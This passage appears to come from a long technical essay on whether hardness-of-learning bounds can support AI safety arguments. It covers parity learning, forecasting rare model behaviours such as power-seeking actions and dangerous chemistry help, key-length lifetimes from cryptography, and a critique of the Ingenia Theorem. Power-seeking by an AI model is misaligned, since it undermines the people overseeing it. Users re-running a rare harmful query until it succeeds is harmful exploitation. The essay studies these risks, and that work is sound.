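The same small network reached 100 percent accuracy with a different training method. Bai and colleagues first included written steps in the examples, then gradually removed them until only the question and answer remained. The finished model answered without writing any steps. Its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed. Training the network to predict the running total internally at each digit also gave perfect accuracy, with no written steps in the examples.

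A model that answers in one go may therefore be working internally through several steps that it first learned in written form. Bai and colleagues say that scaling doesn't help, but they also cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95 percent after fine-tuning, which is good enough for many purposes. They also note that some recent commercial models do multiply large numbers, possibly by calling a calculator or running code, so a correct answer from a deployed system isn't evidence of what its network can do alone.

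*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the digits are laid out. In a line of text, digits that have to interact can be far apart. The paper arranges the products of digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The designers supplied the grid, so the network didn't have to discover it. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute transformers' failures to multiplication itself.

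### Rules that supply their own ladder

The multiplication model learned the digits in a consistent order, easiest first. For some rules, learning the easy parts makes the hard parts learnable too. Consider a target that adds up parities of growing size, with bits written as +1 and −1:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

The last term is a parity of ten bits. With 100 input bits, there are about $2^{44}$ candidates for it, and gradient descent on that term alone would need more examples than a frontier corpus holds. The other terms make it easy. For a neuron with output $\phi(w \cdot x)$, the part of the gradient that pushes weight $j$ towards the target is $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,x_j\,\phi'(w\cdot x)]$, where $\phi'$ is the neuron's slope. Training then proceeds like this:

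1. The single bit $x_1$ is correlated with the target, so the first weight grows.
2. The neuron's slope now depends on $x_1$. Multiplying the term $x_1x_2$ by $x_2$ leaves $x_1$, which is correlated with the slope, so the second weight starts to grow.
3. Once the slope depends on both bits together, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ pushes up the third weight in the same way, and so on up to the tenth.

Each stage searches for one new bit among at most 100, for a total of 955 candidates. Theorists call this structure the *staircase property*. A rule has the more general *merged-staircase property* if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit to those before it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that if training treats all positions alike, a rule on a few bits must have this general property for noisy gradient descent to learn it efficiently as the number of irrelevant inputs grows. They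 extend the result to rules whose terms add several bits at once.

If a step is missing, the network stops partway. For the target $x_1 + x_2x_3\cdots x_{11}$, it quickly learns the first term, which halves the squared error, but then has no intermediate terms to help it learn the parity of the other ten bits. Weak learning has a simpler test. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that, on random bits, an ordinary fully connected network can efficiently gain an advantage over guessing exactly when the target has a noticeable correlation with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. Passing this test does not guarantee that the network can learn the full rule.

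They also give a simple function with no such ladder, the sum of all the inputs modulo 8. If learning parity with noise is hard, an ordinary network trained by stochastic gradient descent can't learn this function from noisy labels in polynomial time. Unlike most of the other theorems, this one covers training on individual examples, but it also gives no threshold size.

The largest parity in a rule is therefore evidence that the rule is hard only if the simpler terms are absent. A condition that matters in the real world probably comes with some simpler features, though they may not form a complete staircase.

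### Once in a million responses

Language models usually sample their responses from a probability distribution, so a model can succeed rarely and fail the rest of the time. If a behaviour appears in one response in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 1 percent chance of producing it, but a billion responses in deployment would include about a thousand cases. If the behaviour never appears in the test, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows up to about 300,000 cases in a billion responses.

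Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from small tests. They estimate the probability, however small, that the model's response to each test query shows the behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so the researchers extrapolate from a small set to a large one. Their forecasts worked for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, so 10,000 test queries support a forecast for ten million, but not for a billion.

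Looking at each query separately also shows how a rare behaviour is spread across queries. An average rate of one in a million could mean that every query has that chance of producing the behaviour, or that one query in a million produces it every time. In the second case, a user who finds such a query can produce the behaviour again by repeating it.

A model can succeed occasionally without having learned anything. If a behaviour depends on getting 20 particular bits right, random guessing succeeds about once in a million tries. Hardness theorems compare a learner with guessing, so they cannot rule out success at this rate. A user who can check each answer, as an attacker can check a guessed key, can then succeed reliably by making enough attempts.

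### The accuracy a harmful behaviour needs

How much success a theorem has to exclude depends on how the harm comes about:

| What the harm requires | Example | What the theorem has to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A slight lean, pooled over many answers | Finding a cipher's key | Any advantage that shows up after pooling |
| Reliable answers on some inputs | Acting on a condition only when it is obvious | An advantage as large as the share of such inputs |
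| One success among many attempts | An answer that the user can check | A success rate above 1 divided by the number of attempts |
| A long chain with no mistakes | A 30-step task without supervision | An error rate of about 2 percent or less per step |

The figure in the last row applies when the chain has to succeed about half the time. If one success in a thousand attempts is enough, each step can fail about 20 percent of the time, so a theorem that excludes only 2 percent error does not rule out that level of success.

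Lowering the required accuracy also changes the size at which a theorem applies. For the network target with 4,096 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, the theorem ruled out DeepSeek-V4-Pro gaining an advantage of about 1 in 4,000, because that would take $2^{65}$ queries and the run makes $2^{59}$. To rule out an advantage of one in a million by the same argument, the tolerance has to be about half a millionth, which lowers the number of queries needed to about $2^{49}$. The run makes about a thousand times as many, so the argument doesn't rule out that advantage. The safety argument therefore has to state which accuracy it means before it cites the bound.

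## Cryptographic key lengths: how long a hardness claim lasts as compute grows

All the thresholds so far are based on the compute budgets of training runs in 2025 and 2026. Later runs may be able to learn a rule that is slightly too hard for these, so a claim of hardness needs a date as well as a size. Cryptographers have faced this problem for decades, because some encrypted messages have to stay secret for 20 years while computers get faster. They have a method for estimating how long a key will stay secure, and some experience of how wrong the estimates can be.

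### Forty quadrillion years

The encryption system RSA uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can read the messages. In August 1977, RSA's inventors offered $100 in *Scientific American* to the first person to decode a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a hypothetical machine that could multiply two numbers of that length and take a remainder every nanosecond.

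Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the number, known as RSA-129, in April 1994, as they describe in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Some 600 volunteers ran a program on more than 1,600 machines, and a supercomputer then combined the results in 45 hours. The volunteers' part took eight months, according to the announcement by Atkins and colleagues. The whole job took 4,000 to 6,000 *mips years*, where one mips year is the computation a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from 1977, does in a year.

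On that scale, Rivest's imaginary machine was worth about 3 million VAXes, so his estimate comes to $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ mips years. We can then split the improvement into three parts:

| Change since the 1977 estimate | Time needed after the change | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 5,000 years on one VAX | 64 |
| Faster machines | 120 years on one 1994 workstation | 5 |
| Pooled machines | 8 months | 7 |

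Each bit gained halves the time. The split is rough, because this kind of program spends most of its time waiting for memory, which MIPS ratings don't measure. About three of the 64 bits may also come from an error in Rivest's figure. He doesn't remember how he got it, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted the zeros. Even so, better algorithms contributed far more than faster or more numerous machines.

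Most of that gain was known in theory within about a year. The 1977 estimate for factoring RSA-129 was about $10^{33}$ operations. The 1978 article that introduced RSA to researchers gave a formula for a newer factoring method, which puts the figure at about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations and lowers the number's apparent security by about 50 bits.

The formula's estimate was close to the actual effort of about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ instructions, partly by luck. The formula contains a term that approaches zero only as the number being factored grows without limit. People usually drop this term, though Atkins and colleagues say that doing so "hardly makes sense". They trust the formula more for extrapolating between numbers of similar size. Scaling up from a measured 120-digit factorization gave a prediction of 4,200 mips years for RSA-129, which was about right.

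They also predicted that factoring a 155-digit number, the size of a common 512-bit RSA key, would take at least 500,000 mips years with the same method, but warned that a newer method might need fewer. In 1999 a team using the newer method factored such a number in less than 10,000 mips years. By 2015, factoring RSA-129 took about a day and $30 of rented computing.

### Choosing a key by year

Arjen Lenstra, one of the people who factored RSA-129, later helped turn this experience into a method for choosing keys. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), proceed like this:

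1. Choose a cipher and a year until which people were willing to trust it. The default is DES, a US standard with a 56-bit key, in 1982. Breaking it takes about 500,000 mips years.
2. Assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and attackers' budgets double every ten years. The effort that counts as infeasible in year $y$ is then
$$5 \times 10^5 \times 2^{(y-1982)(12/18\,+\,1/10)} \text{ mips years}.$$
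3. If trying every key is the best attack, lengthen the key by the same exponent, about 0.77 bits a year.
4. For RSA, assume that better algorithms also halve the cost of an attack every 18 months. The required cost then grows by 1.43 bits a year.
5. Convert that cost into a key length by scaling up from the 512-bit factorization of 1999.

The last step avoids the need for the missing constants. Using the asymptotic formula directly would have overstated the 1999 effort by a factor of about 70. Lenstra and Verheul use it only to compare two key lengths, so most of the error cancels if the lengths aren't too far apart.

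| Year | Key for a cipher with no shortcut | RSA key |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 56 bits | 417 bits |
| 2000 | 70 bits | 952 bits |
| 2026 | 90 bits | 2,236 bits |
| 2030 | 93 bits | 2,493 bits |
| 2050 | 109 bits | 4,047 bits |

RSA keys have to grow much faster because factoring algorithms take far less work than trying every possibility, so each extra bit of key adds only a small fraction of a bit of security. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 2,048 bits until 2030 from NIST and 3,000 bits from BSI, its German counterpart. The 2001 forecast has held up fairly well, since its figure for 2026 lies between the two.

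The method assumes steady progress, and Lenstra and Verheul apply it only to systems they think are unlikely to collapse suddenly. They mention two earlier collapses. A new type of attack "suddenly wiped out" the popular knapsack-based systems in the 1980s, and three groups later showed that one family of elliptic curves was easy to break. They also leave out quantum computers, which would break RSA at any practical key length if someone could build a large enough one.

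NIST's current dates are mainly about that last possibility. Its final roadmap, published on 27 October 2026, covers the move from RSA and similar systems to quantum-resistant ones. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the main dates are:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | Sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods to set up shared keys |
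| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old methods: owners may still use them but must assess the risk |
| 31 December 2031 | Sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant digital signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows the old methods |

Symmetric ciphers are less affected. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST's approved symmetric ciphers can stay in use if they offer at least 128 bits of security.

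NIST starts transitions early because past ones took 10 to 20 years, and because an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a hospital needs ten years to replace its encryption and its records have to stay secret for another 20, the old method has to stay secure for 30 years.

A hardness claim about a trained model, by contrast, does not weaken as compute grows, because the model's training budget is already spent. If a bound rules out a behaviour in a model trained in 2026, it still does so in 2040, provided nobody has trained the model further. The claim expires for new models and for open-weight models that other people continue to train.

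### The lifetime of a bound

The same arithmetic works for learning. Write both the cost that a bound requires and the training budget as powers of two, and call the exponents bits. The *lifetime* of the bound is the number of years until budgets reach that cost:

$$\text{lifetime} = \frac{\text{bits of cost required} - \text{bits of budget available}}{\text{bits of budget gained per year}}.$$

If the compute budget is $2^{89}$ operations and grows fivefold a year, which adds 2.3 bits to the exponent, a problem that takes $2^{100}$ operations stays out of reach for about 5 years and one that takes $2^{128}$ for about 17. If an $n$-bit problem takes $2^n$ operations, each additional bit keeps it out of reach for another five months.

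If the compute required is $n^k$ and there are a million inputs, each increase of one in $k$ multiplies it by a million and adds 8.6 years to the hardness claim's lifetime. A rule with $k = 5$ would be out of reach for less than 5 years, and one with $k = 6$ for about 13. A theorem that gives only $n^{\Omega(k)}$ doesn't determine a lifetime, because it leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified. If that constant were 0.1, each increase of one in $k$ would add ten months.

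The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's figure for the trend, and newer evidence is thin. The estimates for Grok 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5 in 2026 differ by a factor of 2.6, or 1.4 bits. Among open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about three times the compute of Kimi K2 from the year before, or 1.7 bits. Each pair compares different companies, and the Mythos figure is an informal guess, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown. It does suggest trying lower rates:

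| Growth in budget | Bits per year | Barrier at $2^{100}$ | Barrier at $2^{128}$ | Each increase of one in $k$, with $n = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year (Epoch AI's trend) | 2.3 | 5 years | 17 years | 8.6 years |
| 2.6 times a year (Grok 4 to Mythos 5) | 1.4 | 8 years | 28 years | 14 years |
| 1.7 times a year (Lenstra and Verheul's defaults) | 0.77 | 14 years | 51 years | 26 years |

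The lifetimes depend more on the growth rate than on the starting budget. If today's largest run is twice as big as the estimate, every lifetime in the first row is only five months shorter.

Fivefold annual growth also can't continue for 17 years without enormous spending. Getting from $2^{89}$ to $2^{128}$ takes 39 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as Lenstra and Verheul assume, 11 of those doublings come from better hardware and the other 28 have to come from higher spending. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost over $20 quadrillion, around 200 times the world's annual output.

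If spending stopped growing at $100 billion a run, the barrier at $2^{128}$ would last about 43 years. The barrier at $2^{100}$ would still last only about 5 years, because training runs would reach it before they cost $100 billion. The short lifetimes are therefore fairly believable, but the long ones depend on economics that nobody can forecast well.

### Barriers made of data

More compute doesn't produce more examples of a rule, so we have to estimate separately how long a requirement stated in examples will last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about twice as many tokens in 2026 as Kimi K2 did in 2025, an increase of 1.1 bits. We would expect about this much growth if developers split a fivefold increase in compute equally between larger models and more text, since each would then grow by a factor of 2.2. At 1.1 bits a year, a gap in data takes about twice as long to close as an equal gap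 in compute.

Compute stopped being a barrier to learning the parity of 10 bits out of 100 long ago, but by the earlier estimates gradient descent needs about $2^{48}$ examples, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus would hold only $2^{38}$. Closing that 10-bit gap would take about 9 years. If only one document in a million contained an example, the gap would be 30 bits and would take 27 years to close, even if the other documents didn't interfere.

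These figures assume that the supply of text keeps growing at this rate, which is doubtful because people write a limited amount. Developers can generate more text with models, but it helps a model learn a hidden rule only if whatever produces the labels already follows that rule. If the supply of relevant examples stops growing, the barrier lasts indefinitely. It can also disappear at once if someone builds a fine-tuning dataset in which every example follows the rule.

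Also, only one kind of training needs the $2^{48}$ examples. The sample bound that holds for every learner is 44 examples, one for each halving of the $2^{44}$ candidates, and every corpus has long been larger than that.

### Proven bounds and conjectured ones

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so Lenstra and Verheul had to include a term for better algorithms in their key-length model. They estimated the computation needed to break a key from the best attack published at the time. Estimates for learning with errors also rely on the best published attacks, and in about a year machine-learning attacks went from recovering secrets with three nonzero bits to ones with 60.

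A proven statistical query (SQ) bound doesn't need that term. It covers every algorithm that learns from averages estimated to the stated accuracy, including ones nobody has invented yet. When Kou and colleagues found a better way to learn sparse parities, they got closer to the lower bound but couldn't go below it.

A better architecture doesn't shorten the lifetime of an SQ bound, but other gains in algorithmic efficiency can if they increase the budget. For example, lower-precision arithmetic can allow more operations per dollar, and better filtering can raise the share of relevant documents.

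An SQ bound also stops applying if training leaves the class of algorithms it covers or changes the problem. Training data that includes written-out intermediate steps can reduce the computation needed to learn a parity from exponential to polynomial. The lifetime formula can't predict this, because developers decide what goes into the training data. If they include such steps, a barrier with a calculated lifetime of 17 years would offer no protection in the next training run.

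For a conjectured barrier at $2^{128}$, the result depends on how fast algorithms improve. Here compute grows fivefold a year in every row:

| Progress in algorithms | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| None (as for a proven bound) | 17 years |
| Cost halves every 18 months (Lenstra and Verheul's default for RSA) | 13 years |
| Cost halves every 6 months | 9 years |
| One discovery worth 50 bits, as with RSA-129 | None |

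Hardness theorems that assume a secure encryption scheme also give conjectured bounds, so they stop supporting the safety argument if the scheme is broken. But breaking the scheme wouldn't mean that a network has learned the rule. As with Gaussian elimination for parity, a new algorithm helps an attacker who can run it, but it helps a training run only if gradient descent can find an equivalent or the developer builds it in.

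### When AI finds the algorithm

In late 2026, AI systems began to affect the estimates themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography and credited the results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM (the standard version of Kyber) and ML-DSA. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, if the problem grows in a certain way, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows far more slowly than exponential. The main claims also have a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

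At the sizes in use, however, the algorithm is much worse than existing attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside researchers, called the amount of computation the algorithm requires "galactic". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives that amount as at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, or about $2^{1000}$.

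A result that a problem is asymptotically easier than people believed can be as uninformative about a particular key as a result that it is asymptotically hard. An attacker will use the fastest attack available, so a new one that takes $2^{1000}$ operations doesn't shorten the lifetime of a key that older attacks can break in $2^{128}$. Improvements would have to speed up the new attack by a factor of more than $2^{870}$ before it threatened that key sooner than the older attacks do. All the algorithmic progress against RSA-129 reduced the number of operations by a factor of $2^{64}$.

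The result changes what people can safely assume about longer keys. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the panel concluded that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than researchers had believed. The panel expects improvements soon and doesn't know whether they could ever threaten the actual standards. Anthropic said its confidence in structured lattices had fallen, but the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Ordinary learning with errors, which lacks the extra structure, is in the unstructured group.

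Two days later, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* that the agency is concerned adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later.

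Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to an unnamed US official, this warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's. Nobody has said publicly which systems that other discovery affects or how many bits of security they lose, so outsiders can't recalculate how long any key length will stay secure. Lenstra and Verheul assumed in 2001 that unpublished attacks were many years ahead of published ones, so they did not treat the largest key broken in public as the limit of what was possible.

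None of this is enough to estimate a new rate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's earlier July results were improved attacks on a candidate signature scheme and a cipher with rounds removed, and also didn't affect any system in use. It is still reasonable to trust the 18-month default less than before, because it comes from a period when only humans looked for factoring algorithms. For a safety argument that rests on a conjecture, the 9-year row in the table above is probably worth considering alongside the 13-year one.

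AI systems can't find an SQ algorithm that beats a correctly proven SQ bound, but they could find a training method that the bound doesn't cover. An outside panel assesses lattice attacks, while a developer may adopt a new training method without anyone checking which hardness results it has made irrelevant.

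## The claim that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Each of the bounds discussed so far applies to one rule or one family of rules. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim: learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that no method can do it with an amount of computation that grows only polynomially. If this is right, training couldn't produce any danger that requires human-level ability, so the safety argument wouldn't have to examine behaviours one at a time. The Dutch trade publication Computable took the result to mean that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AI through machine learning.

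Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program for it could exist. They deny that anyone can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains a system under ideal conditions. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The problem has these parts:

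- A *situation* $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and a *behaviour* $b$ is a string of some fixed length.
- $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a human might show in situation $s$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws pairs of situations and behaviours.
- $K$ is the length of the longest program that the engineer can store.

The task, which the paper calls *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, satisfies

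$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,024 behaviours and four are appropriate in each situation, a random guess is appropriate 0.39 percent of the time. With $\epsilon(n) = 0.001$, the algorithm has to act appropriately in only about one situation in 200. $\delta(n)$ allows the training procedure to fail most of the time.

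Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be any *non-negligible* functions, which means that each stays at or above $1/n^d$ for some fixed exponent $d$ once $n$ is large enough. For situations of 1,000 bits, $1/n^d$ is one in a thousand if $d = 1$, one in a million if $d = 2$ and $10^{-30}$ if $d = 10$. Even zero is allowed at 1,000 bits, since the condition applies only above some unstated size. "Better than chance" therefore has no definite meaning for one system with inputs of a given length.

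### From two extreme cases to a learner

The proof starts from another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone can draw pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one, and knows that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of length at most $k$ gives the right $y$ every time.
2. No program of length at most $k$ is right with probability above $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

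With $c = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the margin above one half in the second case is about 3 in 10 billion. Although the two cases are so far apart, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which one holds is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient algorithm can do it if a widely believed conjecture is true, a version of P ≠ NP that also covers randomized algorithms.

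Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose an efficient method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give $M$ the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each $x$ as a situation, each $y$ as the behaviour, and $K = k$.
3. Run $M$ several times and test each resulting algorithm on fresh samples.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

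In the first case, $M$ must find a good algorithm at least occasionally, while in the second, no program that short can be good. Running $M$ repeatedly and testing its outputs would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. If $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ are both $1/n$ and $n$ is 1,000, the procedure needs about 3,000 runs to be 95 percent sure of one success, with at least a million test samples per run. If both are $1/n^{10}$, each run needs about $10^{60}$ samples, which is still polynomial in $n$.

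Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the *Ingenia Theorem*. They conclude from it that machine learning may work for trivially simple situations, where $n$ is small, but takes an astronomical amount of time and data at medium to large $n$. They don't say where small ends and medium begins. They expect any system built within the next few decades to be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like without behaving like a human. They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because a tractable way to build and combine them would be a tractable way to build the whole.

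They acknowledge that existing systems seem to contradict their conclusion, and reply that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. The studies they cite date from 2023 or earlier. Their reply also makes the conclusion hard to check against evidence, because it treats apparent success as a sign of poor testing.

### The missing assumption about human data

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto makes the main published criticism in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy argues that the original paper uses $\mathcal{D}$ to mean the distribution of human behaviour in its informal description, but any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in its proof. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail on the strange distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, so step 2 of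 the original paper's argument may not hold.

The proof holds for a method that has to work on every distribution. But then it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A class of problems can be hard even if a particular member of it is easy. As Guerzhoy points out, the general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-complete, yet there is a fast algorithm for lists in which every condition involves only two variables.

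Guerzhoy also says that the same proof would show that classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, is intractable. The formal problem does still make sense if situations are images and behaviours are labels, because nothing in it refers to humans. The argument then fails at the same step, since a method can learn from photographs without being able to learn from arbitrary strings of bits.

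ImageNet is an imperfect counterexample because the 2012 network used images of a single size, and success at one size can't refute a claim about how difficulty grows with input size. Guerzhoy avoids this problem with a simpler example, in which the label is whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. That rule adds up the pixels and compares the total with a cutoff, and standard algorithms learn such rules in polynomial time however large the images are. The substituted proof would imply that this task is intractable too, so it can't establish that any particular task is hard.

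We can test the formal requirement on human behaviour by taking a piece of English text as the situation and the next word its author wrote as the only correct behaviour. About one English word in twenty is "the", so an algorithm that always answers "the" is right about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.001 percent for a random choice from 100,000 words. This algorithm meets the requirement for texts of any length without any training.

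Always answering "the" isn't human-like, as a defender could point out, so the formal requirement doesn't capture what human-like means. This is Guerzhoy's second objection. Proving that learning human behaviour is hard would require a mathematical definition of that behaviour, and nobody has one.

### Attempts to repair the proof

Van Rooij had already stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which makes them less arbitrary than they could be. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little and still allows, for example, distributions of strings that no person would ever produce.

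One could also look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. A candidate is carrying out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose outputs look random. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps, as it did for parity, and that the problem may become artificial if the data leave them out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that appears nowhere in the data, but this hardly shows that human-level AI is impossible. He adds that the training data probably contain code for many of the algorithms that people carry out.

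A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images well partly because they apply the same small detectors across the whole image. According to a 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, an online journal of Dutch language and literature, van Rooij and colleagues have presented the theorem as holding without additional assumptions on the class of models. That generality doesn't resolve the problem, because a learner with the right bias for human behaviour could succeed on human data and fail on everything else. Guerzhoy doesn't count this as an error in the proof. He concedes that suitable biases for human-level AI may never be found, but says that nobody has proved this.

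Children learn to behave like humans partly by observing humans, and the theorem is supposed to cover every method of learning from examples. Children also act and get feedback, so their problem isn't exactly Dr. Ingenia's. But if they succeed because they are born with the right biases, the theorem doesn't rule out a machine having suitable biases too.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published an answer to Guerzhoy. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their paper, as he notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026).

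The 2026 paper also argues that if physical processes on Earth produced humans, and producing them is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. There is a third possibility, because evolution produced humans at a single problem size, and a problem that becomes intractable as it grows can still be feasible at that size.

### One system with bounded inputs

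Suppose someone repaired the proof so that it covered human behaviour. It still wouldn't give the cost of learning at any particular input length. NP-hardness proofs convert one problem into another, and the conversion may make the problem much larger. If a logic puzzle with $N$ variables takes $2^N$ operations and becomes a learning problem on $n = N^4$ bits, that only shows that learning takes about $2^{n^{1/4}}$ operations. The theorem is compatible with every row of this table, which uses the budget of $2^{89}$ operations and counts eight bits per character:

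| Cost of learning | Cost at 1,000 bits | Longest situation within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $2^n$ | $2^{1000}$ | 11 characters |
| $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | $2^{32}$ | 990 characters |
| $2^{n^{1/4}}$ | $2^{6}$ | 7.8 million characters |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context of a million tokens holds roughly four million characters of English, which would be far too long under the first two formulas but short enough under the third.

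Limiting input length doesn't by itself make learning tractable. If situations are 20 bits long, the engineer could make a table that lists a suitable behaviour for each of the roughly one million possibilities. For 1,000-bit situations, the table would need $2^{1000}$ rows.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect that learning needs an astronomical amount of data. As with parity, relatively few examples can identify the right candidate. If some program of at most a million bits makes no errors, about 6.6 million examples rule out nearly all programs within that length that are wrong at least 10 percent of the time. The hard part is finding a program that fits the examples.

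The reduction also needs a learner that stays within the program-length limit $k$, because in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance a longer program might do much better than chance. A learner that may use far more memory than the task requires has an easier problem, which the proof as given doesn't cover. In the sparse parity experiments, wider networks could find a rule from less data than narrow ones.

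Van Rooij and colleagues direct the theorem mainly against people who call human-level AI inevitable. They argue that this claim would require a tractable procedure that is certain to find such a system. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved inevitability. But a developer needs only one system of one size, and a procedure whose computing requirements grow explosively beyond that size would be good enough.

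### The small-inputs objection in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists were arguing about small inputs long before language models. Many of them hold that a theory of a mental ability is plausible only if a brain could carry out the computation in reasonable time. The usual version, the *P-Cognition thesis*, takes this to mean polynomial time. *A Note On Tractability and AI*, a 2013 conference paper, mentions "an immediate objection", which is that human intelligence, like every computing system, has a finite capacity. A brain that handles only small inputs might therefore be able to run an exponential-time algorithm in reasonable time.

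Van Rooij's own earlier work leaves room for this. Slides from a talk by van Rooij (2018) describe NP-hard functions as unrealistic to compute "for all but small inputs". In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) argues that requiring polynomial time may be too strict and could exclude theories that are true. The proposed replacement is *fixed-parameter tractability*, which allows the cost to explode in some parameter $k$ of the input as long as it grows only polynomially in the total size $n$:

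$$\text{cost} \le f(k) \cdot n^{c},$$

where $f$ can be any function and $c$ is a constant. If the cost is $2^k \cdot n$, an input of a million bits with $k = 10$ takes about a billion operations. A cost of $n^k$ doesn't qualify, because $k$ is in the exponent of $n$, and the same input would take $10^{60}$. van Rooij's dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, which the University of Victoria put online in 2017, likewise requires the parameter to be small.

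This makes the objection more precise. The whole input can be large if someone identifies a feature that keeps the problem manageable when it is small, and shows that this feature stays small in practice. In planning a journey, that feature might be the number of stops, however detailed the map is.

The Ingenia Theorem doesn't include a parameter of this kind. It describes a situation only by its length, so it treats long situations with a simple structure the same as those without one. When a theory of some mental ability turns out to be intractable, van Rooij and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest revision that makes it tractable. Applying that advice to AI-by-Learning would mean restricting $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that resemble human behaviour, as Guerzhoy asks. But nobody has identified the parameter that would make human behaviour as a whole easy to learn, so the restriction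 alone doesn't show that it is.

### Gwern's essay and its critics

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, responds to a related argument by the author Ramez Naam and others. They say that the problems that matter grow so quickly in cost that even a much more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones, and so would change little. This concerns what an AI could do once it exists, whereas the Ingenia Theorem concerns whether training can produce it. Some of the essay's answers apply to both:

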